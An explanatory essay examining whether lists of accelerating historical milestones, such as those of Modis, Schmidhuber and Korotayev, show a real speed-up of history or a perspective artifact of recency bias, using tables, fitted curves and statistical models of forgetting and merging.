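# Recency bias in lists of accelerating historical milestones

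## What are milestone lists, and what is the charge against them?

A milestone list is a dated series of events that someone has chosen as the great turning points of the past. Some lists start with the Big Bang, others with the first living cells or the first humans. Many are teaching aids. Biologists and geologists give their students lists of the major events in the history of life, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" compresses the age of the universe into one year.

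Since about 2000, a handful of authors have also used such lists to measure the pace of change. The gaps between milestones in their lists shrink towards the present, which they take as evidence that change has sped up. Some extend the trend to a convergence date, when the gaps would reach zero. This date is also called the omega point or the singularity, though not everyone who writes of a singularity means a point of infinite speed. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, past which it is merely difficult to see.

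Critics suspect that the shrinking is a perspective artifact, a pattern that comes from the observer's position in time and not from history itself.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has compiled milestones for more than twenty years. His recent list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), has fourteen, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence. The dates below are his, counted back from 2000. The last two columns are calculated from them, with each event's age measured up to 2026, the compilation date.

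| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 57% |
| *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 | 67% |
| Earliest burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 75% |
| First cities, agriculture | 10,070 | 4,620 | 46% |
| Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 53% |
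| Classical thought (Buddha, democracy, city states) | 2,536 | 1,121 | 44% |
| Zero, decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 64% |
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 487 | 287 | 56% |
| Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 46% |
| Modern physics, electricity, radio, car, plane | 97 | 46 | 37% |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 60% |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence, big data, social media | −23 (the year 2023) | | |

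### From gaps to a convergence date

Measuring the pace of change from this table requires assuming that the milestones are about equally important. Otherwise, a short gap might only mean that the compiler had started including smaller events. Modis states this assumption and calls it a simplification, but a defensible one because each entry reshaped what came after it.

On that assumption, the rate of milestones is one divided by the gap in years between them. One milestone in 400,000 years is a rate of 0.0000025 a year, and one in 28 years is a rate of about 0.036, some 14,000 times higher. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) credits this calculation to the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who compiled his own list without knowing of Modis's.

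The simplest extrapolation uses the ratio between successive gaps. Across the whole table, each gap is on average about 45 percent as long as the one before. If that continued, the 28-year gap between the Internet and AI would be followed by gaps of 12.6 years, 5.7 years, 2.6 years and so on. These infinitely many gaps would add up to only 23 years, so the milestones would converge in 2046. Modis does not derive such a date from the table, and the date depends heavily on which gaps are used. He remarks that the compression has slowed recently, and the last three gaps (46, 46 and 28 years) shrink by much less each time. Using only those gaps would move the convergence date to about 2122.

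Korotayev fits a curve to the entire series instead. In his equation, the rate of milestones at time *t* equals *C* / (*t*\* − *t*), where *t*\* is the convergence date and *C* is a constant. For an older and longer list by Modis, which reaches back to the origin of the Milky Way, the best fit has *C* close to 2 and *t*\* at 2029. The curve therefore implies one milestone per millennium around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. Panov's list yields a convergence date of 2027. Both curves account for more than 99.8 percent of the variation. The formula divides by zero at the convergence date, but Korotayev does not expect infinite speed. He reads the date as a turning point after which the pace will slow.

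### The charge

The case against this reasoning can take the form of a short argument:

1. A compiler is more likely to list a recent event than an equally important older one.
2. This advantage grows smoothly towards the compilation date, over the whole span of the list.
3. A list compiled in this way would have shrinking gaps even if important events had arrived at a steady rate.
4. Therefore the shrinking gaps do not show that history sped up.

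Recency bias means any effect that gives recent events this advantage. Listing probability is the chance that an event of a given importance and age gets onto a list. The charge is that listing probability falls with age in a way that makes milestones appear to accelerate.

Few people would dispute that recent events have some advantage. *A Look at the Evidence* (Scaruffi, 2018) attributes the sense of living in an age of rapid progress mostly to our knowing the present much better than the past. But if compilers favoured only the last hundred years, entries would crowd the recent end of the list and show no trend before that. The gaps in Modis's table shrink more or less all the way from fire onwards, so a bias that explains them must also favour events 10,000 years old over events 100,000 years old.

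The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) offers a reason why it might. It argues that people lose interest in events as they recede into the past, so someone living in 1600 could have named as many major events from the preceding century as we can for the twentieth. A compiler today groups those earlier events under "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, flight, nuclear weapons and the transistor separately. If compilers group events more broadly the further back they go, at a steady rate, each gap should be roughly a fixed share of an event's age. The post finds a rough match in Modis's older data (an R² of 0.7, where 1 would be perfect). The last column of the table above looks similar, with every gap between 37 and 90 percent of the event's age and most of them near half.

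A real acceleration towards a nearby convergence date predicts almost the same gaps between milestones as recency bias does. For the industrial revolution, which Modis places in 1800, Korotayev's curve implies a wait of about 111 years until the next milestone. A compiler who always leaves a gap of half the event's age would leave 113 years. The gap in the table is 103 years. Fitting curves to the list more carefully will not separate the two explanations, so other evidence is needed.

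Some of the compilers share the suspicion. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber put the convergence date around 2040, but also wondered whether such lists merely reflect how people allot memory to the past. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis concedes that the fading of old events "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He answers that a handful of milestones of the highest importance, chosen from 700,000 years, would probably survive the passage of time.

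### Four biases under one name

Whether that answer works depends on which bias is meant, since "recency bias" covers at least four.

*Record loss* is the disappearance or blurring of evidence about events as they grow older. Modis, for example, dates the domestication of fire to 700,000 years ago in the 2026 table and to 325,000 years ago in an earlier list. The difference is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed by his dating.

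*Salience* is how readily an event comes to mind for a compiler or the public, regardless of its importance. Modis recalls someone telling him he should have listed Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet.

*Early judgement* means rating an event's importance before anyone can see its long-run consequences. For example, Modis had AI on his list by 2025, two years after the date he assigns to it.

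*Historical resolution* is how finely a compiler divides a period into separate events. A coarse division merges many changes into one milestone. Agriculture took millennia to develop but gets a single entry, which the table combines with the first cities. In contrast, a compiler can list nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor as one entry or three.

These effects can occur independently. The industrial synthesis of ammonia, which made modern fertiliser possible, is well recorded but not very salient, while the fall of Troy is salient but poorly recorded. Early judgement does not always favour the present, because a compiler can overlook a recent invention whose importance will be plain in a century. The remedies also differ, since better excavation can reduce record loss but only waiting can correct early judgement.

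Modis's reply has some force against the charge of forgetting, since people seem unlikely to forget an event on the scale of agriculture. It does not address historical resolution, because deciding that agriculture belongs among the greatest milestones does not settle how many milestones to count it as. Panov divides the same period differently. He lists the change from foraging to farming as a separate entry, spread over 12,000 to 9,000 years ago, and groups cities with writing at 4000–3000 BC.

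The choice has a large effect on the gaps. Suppose a compiler split Modis's twelfth entry and listed the first nuclear chain reaction (1942), the transistor (1947) and the structure of DNA (1953). The list would gain gaps of five and six years in a period where Modis has none shorter than 46. A compiler could also split entries at the old end, counting the domestication of wheat, rice and maize in different parts of the world as separate milestones.

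To his credit, Modis merges recent events as well as old ones. In the 2025 paper, which sorts 128 events into fourteen clusters, the entry for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor also includes the Second World War, Sputnik and the founding of the United Nations. But the entries cover very unequal spans. Those events fall within about two decades, while the entry for the wheel and writing also includes bronze metallurgy, the Giza pyramid, Hammurabi's laws and the Mycenaeans, which span at least around two thousand years. This is partly due to his method. To fit so long a period onto one chart, Modis sorted the events into time bins that widen geometrically with distance from the present, so the method merges old turning points that fall into the same wide bin.

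### Objections that resemble the charge

Critics of convergence dates often mix the recency charge with other complaints, such as that growth always levels off. Modis argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth processes which look exponential eventually turn out to be S-curves, rising steeply and then flattening. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis uses a list of 28 milestones ending with the Internet to calculate when the next five would arrive. They would have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021 if the acceleration had continued, and are due in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515 if growth levels off.

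Both sides of this disagreement about the future assume that the gaps measure a real acceleration up to now. Someone who accepts the recency charge thinks the whole pattern is an artifact, and so has no reason to expect either set of dates.

Another complaint is about graphs. Kurzweil published charts of milestones with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples, and the points fall near a straight line descending towards the present. The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that one chart ended about thirty years before it was published. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that epoch-making inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that such a plot shows only that something accelerated in the past, and that nobody can validly extend it. The writer Kevin Kelly went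 further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that on a chart of this type the singularity will always fall at "now", whenever someone draws it. He reposted the essay twenty years later, and it now carries a note calling the singularity "an ongoing illusion".

Kelly's point is a good argument against reading a date off the chart, but a weaker one against the acceleration itself. Milestones spaced evenly, say one every 50,000 years, would form a level line on the same axes, so the graph does not create the shrinking gaps. In Modis's table, the gaps fall from 400,000 years to 28 years without any graph. If recency bias is at work, it came from the compiler's choice of entries.

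Another, simpler suspicion is that authors choose points to suit a theory. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil was doing this, and gave a counter-list of moral milestones, running from 1776 through the American Civil War and women's suffrage to the movements of the 1960s, which would have converged around 1969. Recency bias is a different problem, because it would affect even a compiler with no opinion about acceleration.

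### Exaggeration without invention

The conclusion is only that the gaps fail to show an acceleration, which leaves open whether there was one. The number of milestones listed for a period depends on the number of important events multiplied by the probability of listing each one. Suppose important events came three times as often after 1800 as before, and a compiler was four times as likely to list one from after 1800. The list would show a twelvefold rise. With no real change it would show a fourfold rise, and if the true rate had halved it would still show a doubling. A biased list can therefore make an acceleration look larger than it was, or make a steady or falling rate look like an acceleration, and the raw gaps look much the same in each case.

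At least one quantity, world population, accelerated without any compiler choosing events. It followed a curve of the same form as Korotayev's until the early 1970s. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted that curve in 1960 and obtained a convergence date of 13 November 2026. More people may well mean more inventions, and *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* offers the untested guess that population growth was the main driver over the last two thousand years, with some recency bias on top.

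## Why did an acceleration theorist doubt his own predicted date?

Most of Schmidhuber's 2006 paper surveys new results in artificial intelligence. Its last section, "Is History Converging? Again?", lists milestones that begin 40,000 years ago and converge in 2040. Schmidhuber then gives four reasons to distrust the list.

### Where 2040 comes from

The date comes from the history of computing. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History: Update of 2012*, Schmidhuber (2012) recalls noticing in 2003 that each major breakthrough in computer science had arrived about twice as fast as the one before. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623, and Pascal and Leibniz soon built others. Two centuries later, in the 1830s, Charles Babbage conceived a program-controlled computer. The transistor, the theory of computation and, by 1941, the first working program-controlled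 computers followed about a century later. Half a century after that, in 1990, Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web. If the gaps keep halving, the next ones last 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on. These gaps add up to 50 years, which puts the predicted date at 2040.

This series has only three gaps. Schmidhuber then takes 2040 as given and checks whether the rest of human history fits it. He counts back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes, doubling the distance each time, and finds that the subjects of the major chapters in history books fall close to these points. He puts the error for each date at not much more than 10 percent. The table shortens his entries, and its calendar dates and ranges are calculated from his scale.

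| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Range with 10% error | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | 43,000–34,800 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | 20,500–16,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | 9200–7200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | 3600–2600 BC | Writing, Sumer, Egypt |
| 32 | 520 BC | 780–260 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
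| 16 | AD 760 | 632–888 | Book printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
| 8 | 1400 | 1336–1464 | Mongol empire, guns, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | 1688–1752 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | 1864–1896 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | 1952–1968 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | 1996–2004 | Personal computers, World Wide Web, theory of universal AI |

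A further entry, at a quarter of a lifetime (2020), was still in the future, so Schmidhuber left it open.

Schmidhuber calls this pattern an exponential speed-up, as Kurzweil does with his own charts. Korotayev objects to Kurzweil's use of the word because an exponential curve keeps rising but never becomes infinite at a particular date. Schmidhuber's gaps halve with every milestone rather than every fixed number of years, so the rate of milestones follows the curve Korotayev prefers, which does have a convergence date.

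The 10 percent error allows a wide range of dates. Of the 640 years between AD 760 and 1400, 192 (30 percent) are within range of one date or the other, and the share is the same between any two neighbouring entries. So an event placed at random would have about a 30 percent chance of fitting. Most entries also name several developments. If a compiler has three candidates for an entry, the chance that at least one fits is about two in three. Even so, some of the named events fall outside their ranges. The Reformation began in 1517, about fifty years too late, and the Web is a few years too early.

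### The reasons for distrust

Schmidhuber was born in 1963 and admits he would very much like to witness the convergence. He writes that he should not expect to live long past 2040, and that this may lead him to find patterns that suit his wishes while ignoring others. Lanier had a similar suspicion about Kurzweil. The list's loose fit leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking, which is a separate problem from recency bias.

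Using other people's milestones can guard against a single author's wishes, and Kurzweil drew his from lists by various historians. Schmidhuber answers that these historians are all contemporaries and presumably share a similar bias. If so, they will tend to agree about which events look most important, and adding more of them won't correct the bias. Lists by historians from another era would be a better check.

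Schmidhuber therefore imagines a historian in 1525 who dates the Western printing press to about 1444. The European rediscovery of America came 48 years later, in 1492, and the Reformation about 24 years after that, in 1516. If the gaps keep halving, the next breakthroughs are due after 12, 6 and 3 years, in 1528, 1534 and 1537. All the gaps after 1516 would add up to 24 years, so the milestones would converge on 1540.

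The historian is invented, and the example rests on only two gaps, whereas Schmidhuber's own list has ten. Any two gaps will produce a convergence date if the second is shorter than the first. But the 1525 list is easy to extend. Repeatedly doubling the distance back from 1540 gives the years 1348, 1156, 772 and AD 4. A Christian historian in Europe could have offered the Black Death (1348), Saladin's capture of Jerusalem (1187), the coronation of Charlemagne (800) and the birth of Christ. All four are within Schmidhuber's 10 percent, and the list now has seven milestones and six gaps. These events were chosen with the answer in mind, but choosing them takes only a few minutes, and the result looks about as convincing as the list that converges in 2040.

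Schmidhuber writes that his historian would also have relied on other events that are now mostly forgotten. This suggests that the historian's mistake was to overrate recent news. But in the 2012 update, Schmidhuber notes that *TIME LIFE* magazine's millennium issue ranked printing, the rediscovery of America and the Reformation as the three most influential events of the last thousand years. If that ranking is right, the historian judged their importance correctly and still got a false convergence date. A defender of acceleration could reply that change did speed up around 1500 and then slowed down again. On that reading, the example shows the risk of extrapolating but doesn't settle whether the acceleration up to 1525 was real.

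Schmidhuber's remaining reason is his conjecture that the pattern arises because individual memories and history books both give equal space to time intervals that double in length going back. Events from two to four lifetimes ago (160 to 320 years) would then get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago (320 to 640 years). If a history book gave each interval one chapter, each chapter would cover fewer years than the one before it, no matter what had happened. This is especially awkward for Schmidhuber's list because he defines his milestones as the subjects of major chapters in history books.

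He adds that only a few "important" memories would survive so much compression. Important events would then seem to accelerate towards every observer, whatever century they lived in. He suggests this may explain why people in every age have prophesied that the world would soon end.

The update also has a second version of the rule, in which the space given to everything older than *n* years is proportional to 1/*n*. Older periods lose space faster under this version, since the interval from 320 to 640 years ago would get only half as much space as the one from 160 to 320. Schmidhuber relates it to his "Speed Prior", which assigns higher probability to whatever is quicker to compute. He calls both rules plausible but gives no data for either.

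The conjecture explains the older milestones on his list better than the recent ones. If memory gives equal space to intervals that double in length going back from the observer, the milestones should converge on the observer's date, 2006, rather than on 2040. That 34-year difference is negligible for agriculture but large for recent events. In 2006, the last two dates on the scale, 1960 and 2000, were 46 and 6 years in the past. Doubling intervals would have put about two more milestones between them, around 1982 and 1994. So memory might account for the general shape of the list, but the predicted date still depends on the three gaps in the history of computing.

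Schmidhuber still did not withdraw the date. He raises the memory explanation only as a question, in the abstract and at the end of the paper, and does not answer it. Modis, by contrast, tried to rebut the similar worry about fading events.

### Later versions of the claim

In 2012 Schmidhuber kept the date and all four reasons for distrusting it. He also called the extrapolation from computing "naive", and compared a person predicting the future of humankind to a neuron predicting what its brain will do. He added that, after 10,000 years of civilisation, it would not matter much if the date were wrong by a few decades. That may be true of the forecast, but moving the convergence date to 2070 would shift the scale's 1960 to 1990 and its 2000 to 2030, and the milestones he lists for those dates would no longer fit.

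The update adds an entry at an eighth of a lifetime, or 2030. He expects that by then there will be roughly as many people as grey-matter neurons in one human brain, and he asks whether self-improving machines will start a runaway evolution.

In a hostile comment published alongside Schmidhuber (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello described his closing doubts as humility bordering on "a crestfallen concession". They commended him for admitting that desire might be at work, but did not address the memory conjecture. They also accused him of choosing breakthroughs to match the kind of AI he worked on, and proposed IBM's Watson system as the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium. Their complaint about selection is fair, but critics of a milestone list are also judging recent events early. Neural networks, which Schmidhuber favoured, went on to dominate the field,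 while Watson's approach did not.

A decade later the list had become much longer. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, starts from the Big Bang and repeatedly divides the time by four, a pattern he says he found in 2014. A quarter of 13.8 billion years is about 3.5 billion, when life emerged on Earth. Further divisions lead to:

- mobile, animal-like life (900 million years ago)
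- mammals (220 million)
- primates (55 million)
- hominids (13 million)
- stone tools (3.5 million)
- controlled fire (800,000)
- anatomically modern humans (200,000)
- behaviourally modern humans (50,000)
- agriculture and the first settlements (13,000)
- a population explosion in the Iron Age (3,300)
- guns, cannons and rockets in China (800 years before the convergence)
- the industrial revolution (200 years before)
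- the end of the Cold War and the start of the Web (50 years before)

The final step before the convergence is cheap AI with the power of a human brain. In December 2022 he predicted this for about 2030, and in the December 2025 revision he moved it to about 2029. He left the convergence date at "2040 or so".

The earlier versions gave a page of reasons for doubt, but the timeline now has only a bracketed remark that readers should take it all with a grain of salt, with a reference to earlier work. Schmidhuber does report that he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, and that only quarters seemed to work. It is good that he mentions this, but trying several ratios and keeping the best one weakens the result, because it makes a chance fit more likely.

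Comparing the two lists is a better test than looking at either alone, since they share an author and a convergence date. Four milestones appear in both: the worldwide spread of modern humans, agriculture, Chinese guns and the Web. Each is about 29 percent further from 2040 on the newer scale than on the older one. Agriculture, for example, falls 10,240 years before 2040 on the older scale and about 13,200 years before it on the newer. With an error of 10 percent, the date on the older scale could be at most 11,264 years before 2040 and the date on the newer one at least 11,800, so the ranges do not overlap. The ranges for the other three milestones do not overlap either.

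Agriculture took millennia to develop, so both dates are defensible. But if an event can be moved by three thousand years to fit the scale, its agreement with the scale is weak evidence. In 2006 Schmidhuber called writing the most important invention of recorded history, yet writing and printing no longer appear on the newer scale. These changes don't affect the convergence date, because Schmidhuber did not derive it from the milestones.

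The newer scale also skips a forecast that had come due. In 2012 Schmidhuber expected the next radical change in computing before 2020, but dividing by four goes straight from about 1990 to the late 2020s. He could have claimed some success with the earlier forecast. The old scale had predicted a milestone 20 years before 2040, and Modis dates his AI milestone to 2023, 17 years before 2040. That is just outside the 10 percent error, and reasonably good for a forecast made so far ahead. However, it is only one successful forecast, and it relies on an early judgement about AI.

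In the same work, Schmidhuber explains how milestone lists depend on when they are compiled. A history of AI written in the 1980s, he says, would have emphasised theorem proving and expert systems. One written in the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines, a statistical method for classifying data, and one written in the 2020s must emphasise neural networks. Each history emphasises whatever was driving successful applications at the time. He wonders what kind of AI history will prevail in twenty years, and leaves it to future historians to correct any bias of his era. But he does not extend this to the timeline from the Big Bang, where the entry for about 1990 includes his own team's work on neural networks.

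## How can a steady history look like an accelerating one?

In a simple model, important events happen at a true rate *r*(*t*) in year *t*, and a compiler lists an event of age *a* with probability *p*(*a*). The rate of listed milestones is *r* multiplied by *p*, and a reader of the list sees only this product.

Palaeontologists use this model for dead shells on the seabed, but for milestone lists it is only an illustration, not an established theory. Tomašových, Kidwell and Barber (2015), in *Inferring skeletal production from time-averaged assemblages*, treat the ages of shells in a sample as depending on how many animals died in each period and how likely a shell is to last. Suppose animals die at a steady rate and half of all shells disintegrate within a century. A sample will then contain twice as many new shells as century-old ones, and anyone who ignored the losses would think the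 population had grown.

### The same number in every doubling

Suppose history were steady, with one important event every ten years. Suppose also that an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age, so an event twice as old is half as likely to be listed.

If important events happen once every ten years, ten happened between 100 and 200 years ago. A compiler who lists one in ten of them ends up with one milestone. A hundred happened between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago, but they are ten times as old, so the compiler lists one in a hundred, which is again one milestone. A thousand happened between 10,000 and 20,000 years ago, and the compiler lists one in a thousand of those, which is also one.

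In symbols, *p* = *k*/*a*, where *k* is a constant. The expected number of entries between ages *a* and 2*a* is the integral of *rk*/*x* from *a* to 2*a*, which equals *rk* ln 2. This doesn't depend on *a*, so every doubling of age holds the same expected number of entries. This is Schmidhuber's conjecture about memory in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, written as a formula. The gaps between entries shrink in proportion to age even though events occur at a constant rate.

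A list compiled in 2000 might include events from 1600, 1800, 1900 and 1950, which are 400, 200, 100 and 50 years old. The gaps between them are 200, 100 and 50 years. If the gaps kept halving, the next ones would be 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years, and all the remaining gaps would add up to 50 years. The milestones would therefore converge on 2000, the year the list was compiled. A compiler in 1500 who chose events of the same ages would list 1100, 1300, 1400 and 1450. The gaps would be the same, but the milestones would converge on 1500.

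Kurzweil's charts with two logarithmic scales plot time as years before the present, so gaps proportional to age can only reach zero at the present. Korotayev's curve avoids this because its convergence date is fitted to the data.

The 1/*a* rule cannot hold right up to the compilation date. It would require a milestone from last month and another from last week. Drum found roughly this absurdity when he extended Kurzweil's line in Washington Monthly. The rule also gives very recent events a probability above 1. Changing it to *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *b* is some number of years, solves both problems. The compiler is then certain to list a brand-new event and has an even chance of listing one that is *b* years old. For events much older than *b* years, the probability is still almost inversely proportional to age.

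With this rule, the gaps converge *b* years after the compilation date. If *b* is 29, a list compiled in 2000 converges on 2029, the date Korotayev obtains from Modis's older list, which counts its ages back from 2000. So a convergence date a few decades in the compiler's future does not rule out recency bias. But *b* can take any value, so choosing 29 to match Korotayev's date is not evidence of the bias.

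### Other shapes of bias

Many biases favour recent events without making milestones appear to converge on a date. The table shows the average spacing between listed milestones in a steady history under four rules. Each rule is set to give a spacing of 50 years for events 100 years old, and the other figures follow from that rule.

| Listing probability | 100 years ago | 1,000 years ago | 10,000 years ago | 100,000 years ago |
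|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/√age | 50 | 158 | 500 | 1,580 |
| Falls as 1/age | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Falls as 1/age² | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Halves every 1,000 years | 50 | 93 | 48,000 | more than 10³¹ |

The first three rules are powers of age. Under the square-root rule, the gaps shrink towards the present so slowly that the list would have about 52 milestones between 100,000 and 200,000 years ago, where Modis's older list has two. Under the 1/age² rule, which matches Schmidhuber's second version of his conjecture, milestones become rare so quickly with age that the list would probably contain nothing more than 1,000 years old. Only a power close to 1 keeps each gap at a roughly constant share of an event's age. Korotayev's best fits have powers of 1.003 for Modis's list and 1.01 for Panov's, so a bias that explains either list by itself must have nearly the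 same power.

The last rule is exponential forgetting, in which a fixed share of the remaining events drops out in each period. With a half-life of about 1,000 years, an event 200 years old would still have 87 percent of its original chance of being listed, but almost nothing from the distant past would remain. No single half-life produces shrinking gaps between events both from 1800 to 1950 and from 100,000 to 10,000 years ago.

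Exponential loss can also make a real burst of activity look more recent than it was. Tomašových and colleagues show that a bell-shaped peak in shell production appears too recent by the loss rate multiplied by the square of the peak's standard deviation. If production peaked 5,000 years ago with a standard deviation of 1,000 years, and 0.1 percent of shells disappeared each year, the peak would seem to be only 4,000 years old. A cluster of milestones could look too recent for the same reason.

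But loss need not be exponential. In one of their models, shells disintegrate quickly near the surface of the seabed and slowly once buried, so the average loss rate falls as the surviving shells get older. The same could be true of historical events if most are soon forgotten but a few get into textbooks and stay there. With this mixture of fast and slow forgetting, the share of events still remembered can fall roughly as a power of their age over a long period.

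The shape of the loss curve has to be determined from data. In *Everything is not yet lost*, Brown fitted three kinds of curve to the ages of volcanic deposits. A Weibull curve, in which the loss rate can change with age, fit better than the exponential and power-type curves. *Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe* applies an earlier formula for archaeological remains, which uses a power of about 1.39 of age plus 2,176 years. The added constant makes the curve nearly flat over recent centuries, so this kind of loss would have little effect on the gaps between modern milestones.

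### Merging events instead of omitting them

A compiler who forgets nothing can still produce the same pattern by grouping older events into longer blocks. Suppose again that an important event happens every ten years. The ten events from 100 to 200 years ago become one milestone, as do the twenty from 200 to 400 years ago and the forty from 400 to 800. Each block is twice as long as the one after it, so the gaps between milestones double going back in time.

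In the model, an event in a block of forty counts as one fortieth of a milestone. This has the same effect as a listing probability of one in forty, so blocks that grow in proportion to age reproduce the 1/*a* rule. Coarse historical resolution is harder to rule out than forgetting because better archives would not help if the compiler already has the events and combines them.

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* discusses a related effect in measurements of biological and cultural change. Measured rates are lower over long intervals than short ones, partly because researchers tend to use coarser categories for long intervals and so miss any change within a category. A historian who treats "the Iron Age" as one unit likewise misses the changes within it.

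The spacing of Modis's older list gives some reason to suspect merging. Its 27 milestones are separated by 26 gaps, and 25 of these are between a third and three quarters of the age of the event before the gap. If the compiler had included events by independent chance under the 1/*a* rule, some entries would have landed close together and others far apart, and only about 11 gaps would be expected in that range. Random omission alone therefore explains the list poorly. Blocks that widen with age would space the entries this evenly, but so would a real acceleration if it was very regular.

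### Why the list cannot settle the matter

A perfect record of an accelerating history gives a milestone rate of *C*/(*t*\* − *t*). A steady history whose milestones are listed with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*) gives *rb*/(compilation date + *b* − *t*). These are the same formula with different names for the constants, so even a longer and better-dated list would fit both equally well.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, and biologists have a well-studied version of it. They try to estimate how often species formed and died out in the past from the family tree of living species, which leaves out the extinct branches. Rannala and Yang (2025), in *Reading tree leaves*, explain that the tree depends on the rate at which new species formed multiplied by the chance that a lineage left living descendants. Many different histories of speciation and extinction give the same product,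 so biologists could not distinguish them even with an infinitely large tree.

Biologists can avoid the problem by assuming that the rates changed only in steps. Someone studying milestones could likewise assume a particular shape for *p*, but the answer would then depend on that assumption. Rannala and Yang also point out that another kind of data can sometimes distinguish models that the original data cannot.

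Archaeologists have studied how a bias of this kind can reverse a trend. They often use the number of radiocarbon dates from a period as a rough guide to its population, although older remains are less likely to survive. *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates* (Crema 2022) describes a model by Surovell and Brantingham in which a shrinking population leaves a growing record. If a population fell by 1 percent a century while 2 percent of its remains disappeared each century, the surviving record would grow by about 1 percent a century.

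One precaution is to work out what record a steady past would have left and compare the actual record with it. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* does this by assuming a population of constant size and calculating how its remains would thin out with age. Only departures from that curve count as evidence of population change. Similarly, a list of milestones could be compared with the 1/*a* curve instead of with evenly spaced events.

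Even a near-perfect fit does not rule out this problem. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, examined five biological datasets in which rates seem to rise towards the present or over short intervals. Each rate was an amount of change divided by a length of time, and researchers had plotted it against that same length of time. O'Meara and Beaulieu shuffled the amounts of change at random, which removed any real relationship with time, and the pattern remained. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, their model explained 86.9 percent of the variation when fitted to the real data and 85.6 percent when fitted to shuffled data.

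Milestone lists have a milder version of this weakness. Korotayev divides one by the gap after a milestone and plots the result against the time remaining until the convergence date. The gap is part of that remaining time, so the two quantities are bound to be related. The gaps also range from 6 billion years to 45 years, which makes moderate errors almost invisible. In Modis's older list, a typical gap differs from the curve by about 20 percent, and the gap after the first stone tools is 54 percent longer than the curve predicts, yet the curve still accounts for 99.89 percent of the variation.

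A second list, which shows change slowing down, gives an even better fit. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2023) divides the early universe into phases and finds that the rate of change after the Big Bang was 0.549 divided by the time elapsed. This formula accounts for 99.9996 percent of the variation. Many of the phases end at round powers of ten, such as 10⁻¹², 1, 10 and 1,000 seconds. When each phase is much longer than everything before it, the time from the Big Bang to its midpoint is about half its length, so the constant has to be close to 0.5 whatever happened in the phase. Any list spaced like this would fit almost as well, although the early universe did change faster at first.

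Tomašových and colleagues dated 253 shells of one clam species from different depths off southern California and estimated when the clams had been most abundant, after correcting for shell loss. They checked these estimates against a separate record of sea level, since the species prefers a narrow range of depths and would have moved as the sea rose, and found that the two agreed well. A similar check on milestones would need evidence about *p* that does not come from the lists.

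### How large would the bias have to be?

Korotayev's curve for Modis's list has a rate of 2.054 / (2029 − *t*). The constant would be exactly 2 if each entry were twice as far from the convergence date as the entry after it, so the list is very close to the simple example above. The table shows how far an event's probability of being listed would have to fall, compared with 1829, if important events had come at a steady rate and bias explained the whole trend.

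| Time before 2029 | One listed milestone every | Fall in listing probability since 1829 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years (1829) | 100 years | none |
| 2,000 years (AD 29) | 1,000 years | 10 times |
| 10,000 years | 4,900 years | 50 times |
| 200,000 years | 100,000 years | 1,000 times |
| 2 million years | 1 million years | 10,000 times |
| 2 billion years | 1 billion years | 10 million times |

A tenfold fall between 1829 and the first century does not seem impossible. It would mean that for every listed milestone from around AD 29, the compiler left out or merged nine others that mattered as much. Lost records, low salience and broad categories might together explain that.

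Recency bias alone is harder to defend as an explanation over 10,000 years. If important events had always come once a century, there would have been about 98 between 8000 BC and 1829, but Modis lists five. Anyone who attributes the whole gap to bias has to find the other 93. Bronze, the alphabet, coinage, paper and the domestication of the horse are reasonable candidates, but it is hard to name 93 changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. A defender of the bias explanation could reply that the industrial revolution was many smaller changes, and that nobody has a fixed unit for counting them. That is a fair reply, but it also makes the claim of a steady rate difficult to test.

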